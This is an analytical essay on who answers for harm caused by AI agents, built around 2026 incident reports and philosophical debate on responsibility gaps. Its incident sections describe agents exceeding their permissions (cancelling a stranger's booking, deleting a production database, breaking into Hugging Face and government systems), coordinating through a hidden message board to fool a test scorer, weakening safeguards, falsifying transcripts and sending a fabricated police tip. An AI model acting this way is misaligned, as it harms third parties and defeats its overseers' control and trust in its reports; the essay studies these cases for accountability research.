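# Responsibility, accountability and liability for the actions of capable AI agents

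## What a capable agent can do and why it cannot answer for it

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that chooses and takes actions with tools or accounts to reach a goal, with limited human direction. People use agents to write and run code, buy things, send email and book appointments. Some of those actions harm someone, and the harmful step may be one that nobody ordered and nobody noticed until afterwards. A court cannot fine the software or send it to prison. Lawyers, legislators and philosophers therefore ask which people or companies should answer for what an agent does, and whether rules developed for employees and defective machines still suit agents.

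### The parties

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. In its January 2026 governance framework for AI agents, Singapore's government acknowledged that "there is no consensus on what defines an agent" (quoted in Raji and Bashir, 2026, *Towards Agentic AI Governance*). The framework instead lists common features: some independent planning, and action over several steps toward a goal set by a user. In Raji and Bashir's example, a text-generating model can draft a trip itinerary, while an agent can also make the bookings and check that they do not clash with anything else in the calendar.

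A model becomes an agent mostly through scaffolding, the software that connects it to a web browser, a file system or other tools. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent if it can work from vaguer goals, take more consequential actions and adapt better when circumstances change. Each of these abilities matters for responsibility because it takes some decisions away from the person who set the task.

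People and companies have different roles in relation to an agent. The developer builds or trains the model or the agent. The deployer runs an agent in its own business or service, as a bank might on its customer helpline. The user gives the agent a task. One party can hold two of these roles. Several parties can also share a role, as when one company trains the model, another writes the scaffolding, and a third adapts the result for hospitals. Interface calls the difficulty of tracing a harm through such a chain the "many hands" problem, and it gets worse when agents pass tasks to other agents.

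### How much agents can do

People now hand agents hours of skilled work at a time. The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how the company's own researchers use coding agents. From March to October, the share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those estimated at four to eight hours. The kind of work made a bigger difference than its length. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October, the estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

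Those are one company's estimates about its own staff, who choose what to delegate. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise since March may not be due to greater ability alone. Fortune (2026) also reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI had needed at least one human intervention. Still, agents are clearly becoming more capable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the independent evaluator METR that the capabilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

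The AI researcher Ethan Mollick coined the term "jagged frontier" for the boundary where AI excels and then suddenly fails. VentureBeat (2026) took the term from Stanford's annual AI Index, which found earlier that year that agents failed about one in three attempts on structured benchmarks. For assigning responsibility, this unevenness matters more than average performance, because a user who has watched an agent do ten jobs well has good reason to stop checking and no reliable way to tell if the eleventh is one the agent is likely to do badly.

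A second problem with completion rates is that, by themselves, they measure only whether the task got done. An agent that reaches its goal by breaking into something still counts as successful.

### The fitness-class case

Andrew Bird, who lives in Melbourne and works for a commercial AI company, wanted a spot in a Pilates class that was often overbooked. He asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to choose its actions, to get him one. The AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* page dates the episode to 30 April 2026. The Australian broadcaster ABC News reported it on 10 August, and Bird wrote about it on his blog.

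The agent first found a flaw in the booking system and used it to reserve classes further ahead than the system was meant to allow. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that it booked months beyond the limit, while *Week in review* (2026), a bulletin from AUSCERT, an Australian cybersecurity response team, reports weeks. Then Bird, who was fourth on the waiting list for one class, asked the agent about moving up. Axios reports that he asked the agent to move him up, but according to 钟 (2026), in *让AI帮忙预约健身课，它却黑掉了整个系统*, an article for the Chinese technology site IT168, he asked whether there was any way to move up. The difference might matter a good deal to a lawyer, since a question gives weaker authority than an instruction.

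Either way, the agent discovered that the system did not check who was cancelling whose reservation, and it cancelled the reservation of the person in first place. The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) published part of the agent's message telling Bird about this. The agent described the cancellation as a test, added that "it actually went through", and pointed out that Bird had already moved from fourth to third. Bird told it to put the stranger back, and it replied that it could not. 钟 writes that, at Bird's insistence, the agent then drafted a report of the flaw and sent it to the company that supplies the gym's software.

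The break-in is best treated as an allegation, because most of what is public seems to come from Bird and from the agent's own messages. Bonk (2026) also uses "reportedly" in the headline, *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* says the agent bumped another person from the class. But according to the agent's own message and an 11 August statement from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, that person lost a place on the waiting list.

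ASD (2026) used the case to illustrate specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves an objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended. According to the directorate, Bird did not explicitly approve the removal. The incident was much smaller than the break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had carried out that July. But its facts are simple enough to analyze under every legal theory, and almost anyone could have been the user.

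### Kinds of responsibility

"Who was responsible?" runs several questions together, and the fitness case pulls them apart.

Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to establish, but it settles the least. The agent's request to the booking system removed the stranger from the list, but it was not the only cause. The removal also would not have happened without Bird's request or Anthropic's training of the model, or if the software company had written one more check into its code.

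Moral responsibility is the relation to an outcome that makes it appropriate to blame a person for it, expect them to repair it, or demand their reasons. It usually depends on what the person knew and could control. Bird did not know what the agent was about to do, and by 钟's account he was shocked when he found out. He still tried to reverse it, and most people would think less of him if he had shrugged and kept the better place. Some philosophers hold that cases like this leave a responsibility gap, in which it seems someone should be responsible for an outcome but nobody meets the conditions.

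Legal responsibility is whatever a court or regulator may impose on a person under the rules of a particular place. It is usually called liability, which means a legal duty to compensate for harm or exposure to a legal penalty. A person can be liable without being at fault, and blameworthy conduct can go without any legal consequence. In a negligence claim, the injured party has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, as Interface explains, a defendant can owe compensation without evidence that more care would have prevented the harm.

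These are both forms of civil liability, where the injured person sues and the normal remedy is money. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, the burden of proof is heavier, and the outcome may be prison. For most crimes, the prosecutor also has to prove a state of mind such as intent or recklessness. The same cancelled reservation could in principle lead to both civil and criminal liability.

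Accountability is an arrangement in which someone must explain their conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. A person can be responsible without being accountable in this sense. Bird chose to explain himself in public, and nobody with power over him had asked him to.

### What answering for something takes

To be answerable is to be able to explain one's conduct when called on and to bear consequences for it. Companies are artificial, yet courts deal with them every day, so being artificial does not by itself prevent an agent from being answerable. The obstacle is that current agents lack some mundane practical attributes that companies have.

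**A lasting identity.** If the displaced customer wanted to bring a complaint against the agent itself, it would be unclear what to name. The agent could be Claude Opus 4.6, which serves many users at once, or OpenClaw, a project that has changed its name so often that Willison set out to count the names. It could also be the particular installation on Bird's device, with whatever notes it had saved, which Bird could delete in a few seconds. If the underlying model is replaced, the "same" assistant may act quite differently the next day. An employee keeps one body and one name between the act and the hearing, and a company keeps its registration number even if its whole staff is replaced. Interface points out that people often do not know they are dealing with an agent, so the customer may never learn that there is anyone to hold to account.

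**A truthful account.** Bird's agent told him promptly and plainly what it had done. But an agent faces no penalty for a false account, whereas a human witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, and a company that shreds its records risks a penalty for that alone. An agent's explanation is also just more output from the same model, and it may not match the process that produced the act. In a new session a month later, the agent could only reconstruct its reasons from whatever record someone had kept. The log of its actions, which people and companies hold, is therefore more dependable evidence. The systems that check agents also need protection. EconoTimes notes an OpenAI report of 20 October on two internal coding agents that weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

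**Something a penalty can reach.** The agent booked through Bird's access and had no money of its own, so even if a court could award damages against it, there would be nothing to collect. No court can do so at present because, as 钟 observes, only human beings and legal entities such as companies can bear legal responsibility. Giving agents legal personality, the status of being able to hold property and be sued, is still only a proposal. Many employees could not pay for a large loss either, but they have jobs, reputations and liberty to lose, and a company has assets and perhaps a license. It is unclear whether switching off an agent deprives it of anything, which makes doing so a weak basis for punishment.

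Bird could have told his agent never to touch another customer's booking again. The instruction would hold for as long as it stayed in the text the model reads, but it would not change the model itself or any other copy of it. Training can change every copy in a single round. Because developers train AI models with rewards and penalties, the models respond to penalties better than any workforce does, and this may turn out to be the most useful fact about them. But the developer runs the training, so a judge who wants agents to stop cancelling strangers' bookings has to give the developer, or whoever else controls the agent, a reason to make them stop. Axios makes the economic version of this argument, that liability gives companies a financial incentive to find risks and build protections before release.

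On each count, it is a person or a company that has to answer for what the agent does. An employee and their employer can both answer for the employee's actions, but an agent cannot answer for its own, which leaves only the person or company behind it.

### Who might have to answer

钟 names four candidates in the fitness case, and each has something to say in its own defense.

Bird set the goal, supplied the access and kept the benefit, at least for a while, but he did not ask for an intrusion. ASD advises individuals to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and booking an exercise class is about as low-risk as a task can be. In the same statement, ASD also recommends that a human review and approve an agent's actions where they involve third-party services or other users. Bird looks more open to blame on that point, especially because he works in the industry. The AI Incident Database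 lists him as the deployer, although he was using the agent for a personal errand. The label is understandable because OpenClaw runs on the user's own device, with no company between him and the software.

Unusually, nobody sold Bird the agent. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* describes OpenClaw as an open-source assistant built on Claude. Its developers published code, and Bird ran it. It is much less clear whether people who publish code this way owe anything to a stranger on a waiting list than whether a company that had sold Bird a finished booking assistant would.

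Anthropic built the model that chose the steps, and only Anthropic could have trained it differently. But Anthropic supplies the same model for many different uses and did not choose this one. Drexel University law professor Anat Lior told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host and deploy models should bear a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

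The booking software company is a victim of the intrusion, but it is also a possible defendant, because its software apparently let any customer with the technical skill cancel any other customer's place. The gym, which chose the software and took the bookings, might have to explain itself too.

It is also unclear to whom any of them would answer. The displaced customer lost a place in a queue, but Interface notes that tort law, the part of civil law that covers wrongs between people with no contract, typically requires material damage. The software company might complain of the intrusion. A prosecutor might take an interest in unauthorized access to a computer system even if no one lost money. Each would seek something different and have to prove something different: lack of reasonable care, a defect in a product, a guilty state of mind, or in some circumstances only the harm itself. Axios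 describes the choice between liability for carelessness and liability without fault as a core dispute about companies whose agents cause harm. Bird's waiting list raises the questions that every legal and moral theory of agents has to address: who must answer, to whom, and under what standard.

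## Incidents in which agents did harm that no one had ordered

Andrew Bird's agent took one person's place on a waiting list and promptly told Bird. Other agents did more damage in 2026, often to companies and public bodies that had nothing to do with the task, and some victims waited months for an explanation.

### A car-rental database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms and similar businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. According to the AI Incident Database, on 24 April the AI coding agent Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, the same model that Bird's agent used, was working on a task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It found an access token, a kind of password for software, that gave far more access than the task required, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. This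 erased the live database and its recent backups. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that the deletion took one command and nine seconds, with no confirmation prompt from Railway's system.

The company's founder, Jer Crane, published his own account the next day. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, he explained that some of his customers could not operate without the software. PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old backup, so its customers went into the weekend without recent reservations or signups. Railway later recovered the data from off-site backups and patched its safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that Crane blamed Railway's infrastructure as well as the agent. The rental firms that lost the use of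 their records had chosen neither the agent nor Railway.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known vulnerability and must break in and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to its technical report, OpenAI turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet.

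The test was very hard, and some tasks turned out to be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

OpenAI had not intended the agents to discuss anything, but on 8 July a stuck agent found a way to leave messages on an internal software server, and other agents found them. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members produced with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing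 platform. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on dozens of its servers, gained administrator-level control over parts of its systems, and copied private code and data.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out how to generate the flags, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, which would expose the cheating. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions as a motive, though it agrees that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how flags were obtained, so the break-in could not have raised any agent's score.

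METR found that the agents recognized the attack as out of scope and joined anyway, partly out of a general inclination to help their "peers". In reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then noted that the goal was still a solution.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and notified law enforcement. On 19 July, other activity by the agents triggered an alert at OpenAI, and staff found the link to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted its role on 21 July.

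Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for the complete record of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. OpenAI helped with the forensic work, however, and let Hugging Face into a program that gives security teams access to its models. Delangue chose not to sue, according to *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (TechSpot, 2026). *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a public interest law group with no stake in the damaged servers sued OpenAI in September.

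### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took much longer to disclose a breach in Australia. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that in June an OpenAI agent hacked the government's Medicare Statistics Portal and opened public and non-public files. *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 July. The government learned of it in September, roughly two or three months later, depending on which date is right.

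The portal held aggregate figures on health spending. Albanese said that the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Much of his criticism was about the delay, which he called "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). He also complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). Hollingworth adds that the incident may have compromised three other government systems. OpenAI may not be to blame for the whole delay, because emails and text messages cited in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) point to delays in Canberra too.

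### Anthropic's tests

Nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests and broke into the systems of three organizations. TechSpot reports that Anthropic had searched its records of 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents spread across six of them.

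The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth such incident. It judged that the models had behaved badly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. These four do not include a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access in that test.

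Anthropic disclosed more incidents in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in some of them, Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers or got around restrictions to reach data available only to paying customers. Others involved no break-in. In one case, the company had told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, one of those pages was a Philadelphia police appeal for information about an unsolved homicide. The model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms. The model sent the police a tip in which it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description of the killer.

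Police said the tip was flagged as spam and nobody passed it on for investigation. It still went into police records, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and neither the department nor Anthropic knew about it until the company found the tip in its logs on 28 September. Anthropic made it public on 9 October, 83 days after the model sent it. *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (Viviani, 2026) reports that both the company and the police confirmed the episode.

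Anthropic's agents also filed 20 applications on the US State Department's visa website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) explains that the agents used the real site after the practice environments had failed to load. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the department had processed none of the applications when the problem was discovered. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behavior.

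### What people could have foreseen

How foreseeable an incident looks depends a great deal on how narrowly one describes it. Nobody could have predicted that a model would pose as a witness to a killing in Philadelphia, but a company that sends a model to perform tasks on random web pages can expect it to find forms and fill some of them in. At PocketOS, the agent's particular choice was a surprise, but long before AI agents existed, any engineer would have recognized the danger of combining a token that can delete everything with a system that never asks for confirmation.

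OpenAI had the most warning. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission. The people who led the company's response to a security incident on 5 July did not learn of the significance of this. When OpenAI went back over a training run that had contributed to the main model in the attack, it also found that complex cheating had become more common as training went on. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The earlier signs did not show how many agents would join in. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly did so, which someone who had studied agents working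 alone might not have expected.

The four break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests are a different kind of case, because the models were following the instructions for the exercise, but their targets turned out to be real. People could have caught the mistake in the network connection. Still, a tester who tells a model that nothing around it is real should expect it to be less careful, and so has more reason to check that the statement is true.

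### Chances to stop it

A person watching the PocketOS agent would have had nine seconds to react. The false tip was a single form, sent at about 11:30 p.m. during an automated test. In cases like these, people have to control the agent beforehand, through the permissions and instructions they give it.

The Hugging Face attack unfolded over days, and people had several chances to prevent it. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were already using an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the software server, responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew of. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

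The agents moved through Hugging Face's systems before OpenAI's staff noticed. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code in one place to having high-level access across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters in under 13 hours. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face was the first to stop the agents deliberately when it cut off the remaining runs on 13 July, six days before the alert at OpenAI.

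The visa forms are a more ordinary missed chance. Anthropic could probably have prevented the 19 applications in August if someone had read the logs within three months and noticed the one from May. This would not have required anyone to intervene in real time.

### Tracing the harm to a company

PocketOS was running the agent, so it knew at once what had caused the loss. Its customers could see only that their records were gone, and they relied on Crane to tell them why.

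Hugging Face was in a harder position. Its notice of 16 July correctly attributed the attack to autonomous AI agents, but the company did not know whose model was behind them. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, asking whether its own data was safe. Hugging Face might eventually have identified the model's owner without help, since its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. It had security staff, AI tools and more than 17,000 logged actions to work from, and few victims have comparable resources. The Philadelphia police had an anonymous-looking message that appeared to come from a member of the public, and they had no reason to suspect that software was involved.

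Even the developer may not know that its agents caused an incident. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that outside researchers linked OpenAI's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a public store of software packages. Two people familiar with the RubyGems case told Reuters that OpenAI's staff realized their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found it. In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, a researcher in Bielefeld, found signs that agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts in May and used them to probe the company's servers. OpenAI replied that its August report had disclosed the May event, but the researchers believed the probing went beyond what the report described.

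Victims had to rely on the company that held the logs to disclose what had happened, though it had the most to lose by doing so. After the visa forms came to light, the White House's new AI task force demanded that companies disclose unauthorized agent behavior immediately and cooperate with law enforcement. Cross reports that the task force called this "not optional".

### What self-reported incidents can show about frequency

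Together, these reports establish that agents do harm no one ordered, with models from more than one developer and on tasks as routine as filling in web forms. They also give a minimum count of such incidents, but they are much less useful for estimating how often an agent causes harm.

The closest thing to a rate comes from Anthropic's July search, which found six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At OpenAI, about 1,200 agents used the message board out of the tens of thousands that METR says the company launched, which is at least one in a hundred. The two figures count different things, and neither is much use for estimating the risk from a coding assistant in an office, because both companies had removed safeguards for the tests and OpenAI had unintentionally given some of its agents tasks they could not complete. OpenAI maintains that the guardrails on its public products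 would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. That may well be true, but PocketOS lost its database to an agent in ordinary commercial use.

The number of known incidents also depends on where people look. Anthropic's July review covered only cybersecurity tests, so it could not have found the visa application from May. Some of the disclosures between July and October came from companies reading old logs for the first time, so the run of reports does not show that agents were getting worse over those months. Incidents outside the laboratories are probably the least visible. Crane and Bird both chose to go public, but a business that doesn't want to alarm its customers can restore a backup and keep quiet. It is also unknown how many agents did similar work without trouble on the days when others deleted databases.

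Outside investigators can correct some of this, within limits. METR and Redwood had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the full extent of the compromise among the questions the investigators had agreed to leave out. The agreement also excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, which one would need to know to estimate how often such incidents happen. Anthropic's later agreement with METR is broader on this point and gives METR access to transcripts from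 outside the period of the incidents.

In late July, shortly before its investigation at OpenAI began, METR asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documents dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Voluntary reporting discourages companies from searching their logs thoroughly, because those that do look worse than those that don't search. METR acknowledges that, while drafting its findings on OpenAI, it kept in mind that they might discourage other developers from letting investigators in.

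## The argument that nobody is responsible, and the replies

Andrew Bird did not ask for a break-in, and nothing suggests that Anthropic wanted its model to cancel strangers' gym reservations. The argument that such cases leave a responsibility gap predates today's agents by about two decades.

### The argument for machines that learn

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the ordinary way of dividing responsibility for a machine, which assigns it to whoever has control. If the machine works as the manual describes, the operator is responsible for what it does, because the operator can use the manual to predict and steer it. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

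Matthias then imagines an elevator that learns a building's traffic patterns by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can point out that the elevator had been adjusting its own settings since it was installed, so nobody could have predicted what it would do that day. The argument, completed with a step that Matthias leaves out, runs as follows:

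1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. So they are not responsible for what it does there.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias is concerned with the people around the machine and does not argue for step 4, which later writers supplied.

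Matthias argues that having a person supervise the machine would not solve the problem, because many machines work too fast for this or have information that the supervisor lacks. A system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no pathologist would be pointless if a pathologist had to check it. Society could avoid the problem by giving up such machines, but Matthias thinks it will not. Knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance does not help either, because that guarantees nothing about any one of them. But Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning, and several of the replies build on choices like this, made before the machine acts.

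The argument fits current agents imperfectly. Matthias relied heavily on the example of machines that keep learning while in use, whereas the model behind a typical agent stays fixed between releases. Its developer can test the finished model before anyone uses it, which the elevator's manufacturer could not do. But an agent's behavior also depends on the websites, files and messages it encounters, and no developer can test them all. A developer can therefore learn much about how a model tends to misbehave, but not predict what it will do in one customer's account.

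### Weapons and the desire to punish

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war and supplied the missing step. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own, without any malfunction. Its programmers may have warned the military that it could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience will make choices they did not foresee. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer ordered the aircraft to be deployed but did not choose the target.

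The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that holding someone responsible makes sense only if they can be punished, and that punishment has to make them suffer. People could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but this would not be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move others to sympathy. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not control them, but who cannot fully understand the morality of their actions. Because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

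This conclusion applies only to machines that choose their targets in some stronger sense, which Sparrow admits remains "somewhat mysterious". It does not cover weapons that are merely hard to predict. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and Sparrow would treat the weapons that existed in 2007 the same way. Anyone who extends the argument to a coding agent has to explain why the agent is more like a child soldier than an artillery shell.

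Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) turned from war to everyday uses of robots. When people are harmed, they look for someone who deserves punishment. Danaher cites experiments suggesting that people punish according to what they think an offender deserves, even if they say they care more about deterrence. As robots cause more harm, the desire to punish will often have no proper target, which Danaher calls the retribution gap. Danaher holds that retributive blame requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, so the gap can exist even where a court would find a company negligent through ordinary carelessness.

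Danaher worries about what people will do with the unsatisfied desire, though he does not object to robots on this ground. They may lose trust in the courts or pick a scapegoat. After the Second World War, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for crimes that his troops had committed in the Philippines, allegedly without his knowledge. A similarly strict rule for robot makers could lead to punishing people who do not deserve it. Companies could also exploit the way people assign blame. Danaher describes a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds in which people blamed a delivery robot more when it had more autonomy and less when it explained what it was doing. Neither factor shows that a robot deserves blame, but a manufacturer could use such findings to design robots that draw blame away from the company.

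### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four gaps with different causes, only one of which is a gap in blame.

A culpability gap opens when something wrong happens and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. The fitness class may be an example. If Bird could not reasonably have expected an intrusion and the companies involved took reasonable care, the displaced customer was wronged and nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large bureaucracies and corporations produced such gaps long before machines could learn.

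A moral accountability gap makes it harder for people to explain their actions to each other. A doctor who relies on an AI system may be unable to explain a diagnosis to a patient. Jer Crane of PocketOS could tell car-rental firms that an agent had deleted their records, but he had to rely on the agent's own account to explain why.

Public officials have a further duty to explain themselves to citizens, courts or legislatures. A public accountability gap can arise when automation moves decisions from officials to programmers and private contractors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors who could not or would not explain errors in the welfare systems of some US states. Agents could make this worse. If a benefits office used a vendor's agent to request missing documents and close incomplete claims, the official might be unable to tell a claimant why a claim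 was closed, and the vendor might have no duty to explain it.

The last gap concerns active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. People may not realize that they have this duty, or they may lack the skill or motivation to fulfill it. In June 2026, OpenAI staff let a test run continue even though its agents had improvised a message board. The staff could have intervened but apparently did not see why they should. This gap can also make a culpability gap look bigger than it is, because someone who never asked what an agent might do can truthfully say that they did not know.

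### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts writers into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who are concerned. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, give reasons for doubt. They reject the part of step 1 that requires control over events already under way. For example, a driver who knows they have epilepsy might have a seizure at the wheel and injure a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car during the seizure, but most people would still hold them responsible because they knew the risk and chose to drive. Philosophers call it "tracing" when they follow responsibility back from a harm to an earlier choice that the person did control.

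Lauwaert and Oimann apply the same reasoning to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and to the owner of a self-driving car. Neither can know when or where an accident will happen, but both know, or ought to know, what kinds of accident are possible. Their argument is stronger than that of Matthias, who required people to be able to predict the particular act, because we hold drunk drivers responsible even though they could not have known in advance whom they would hit.

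But they also hold that anyone who takes a risk is responsible for it, which is too broad. Every driver knows that driving can kill, yet few people would blame the truck driver in the philosopher Bernard Williams's example, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver with epilepsy is to blame because the risk was unreasonable as well as known. If medication had prevented seizures for years and a doctor had approved the driving, the driver would be much less to blame. Lauwaert and Oimann's comparison with an officer who arms a child has a similar weakness. The officer did wrong by recruiting a child at all, so the example shows little about a deployment that was reasonable to begin with.

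Tracing works well for PocketOS, where people had created a danger that any engineer would have recognized. It works less well for Bird. He may have known that agents sometimes misbehave, but few people would call it reckless to ask one to get him a place in a Pilates class. If the risk is defined more broadly, as the risk that an agent will do something harmful, every user would be to blame for any harm their agent does. The legal test of foreseeability has the same problem. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

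Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also trace blame to earlier decisions. They would blame a manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable vehicle on the road, but they are less sure about blaming its engineers, who have less say in such decisions.

### Whether a gap in blame matters

Others do not dispute the five steps and accept that a gap exists, but they deny that it is a serious problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call them deflationists and discuss a version of this view by Simpson and Müller, who compare AI to bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and people accept that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if it reduces risk overall, keeps the risk to each person to a minimum and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

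The comparison works only if people know what reasonable precautions are. They largely do for bridges, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this is still in dispute for AI. They also object to leaving the acceptable failure rate to engineers, and note that courts judging medical negligence have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions. These are good objections for now, though the first will lose force if clear standards for building and running agents emerge.

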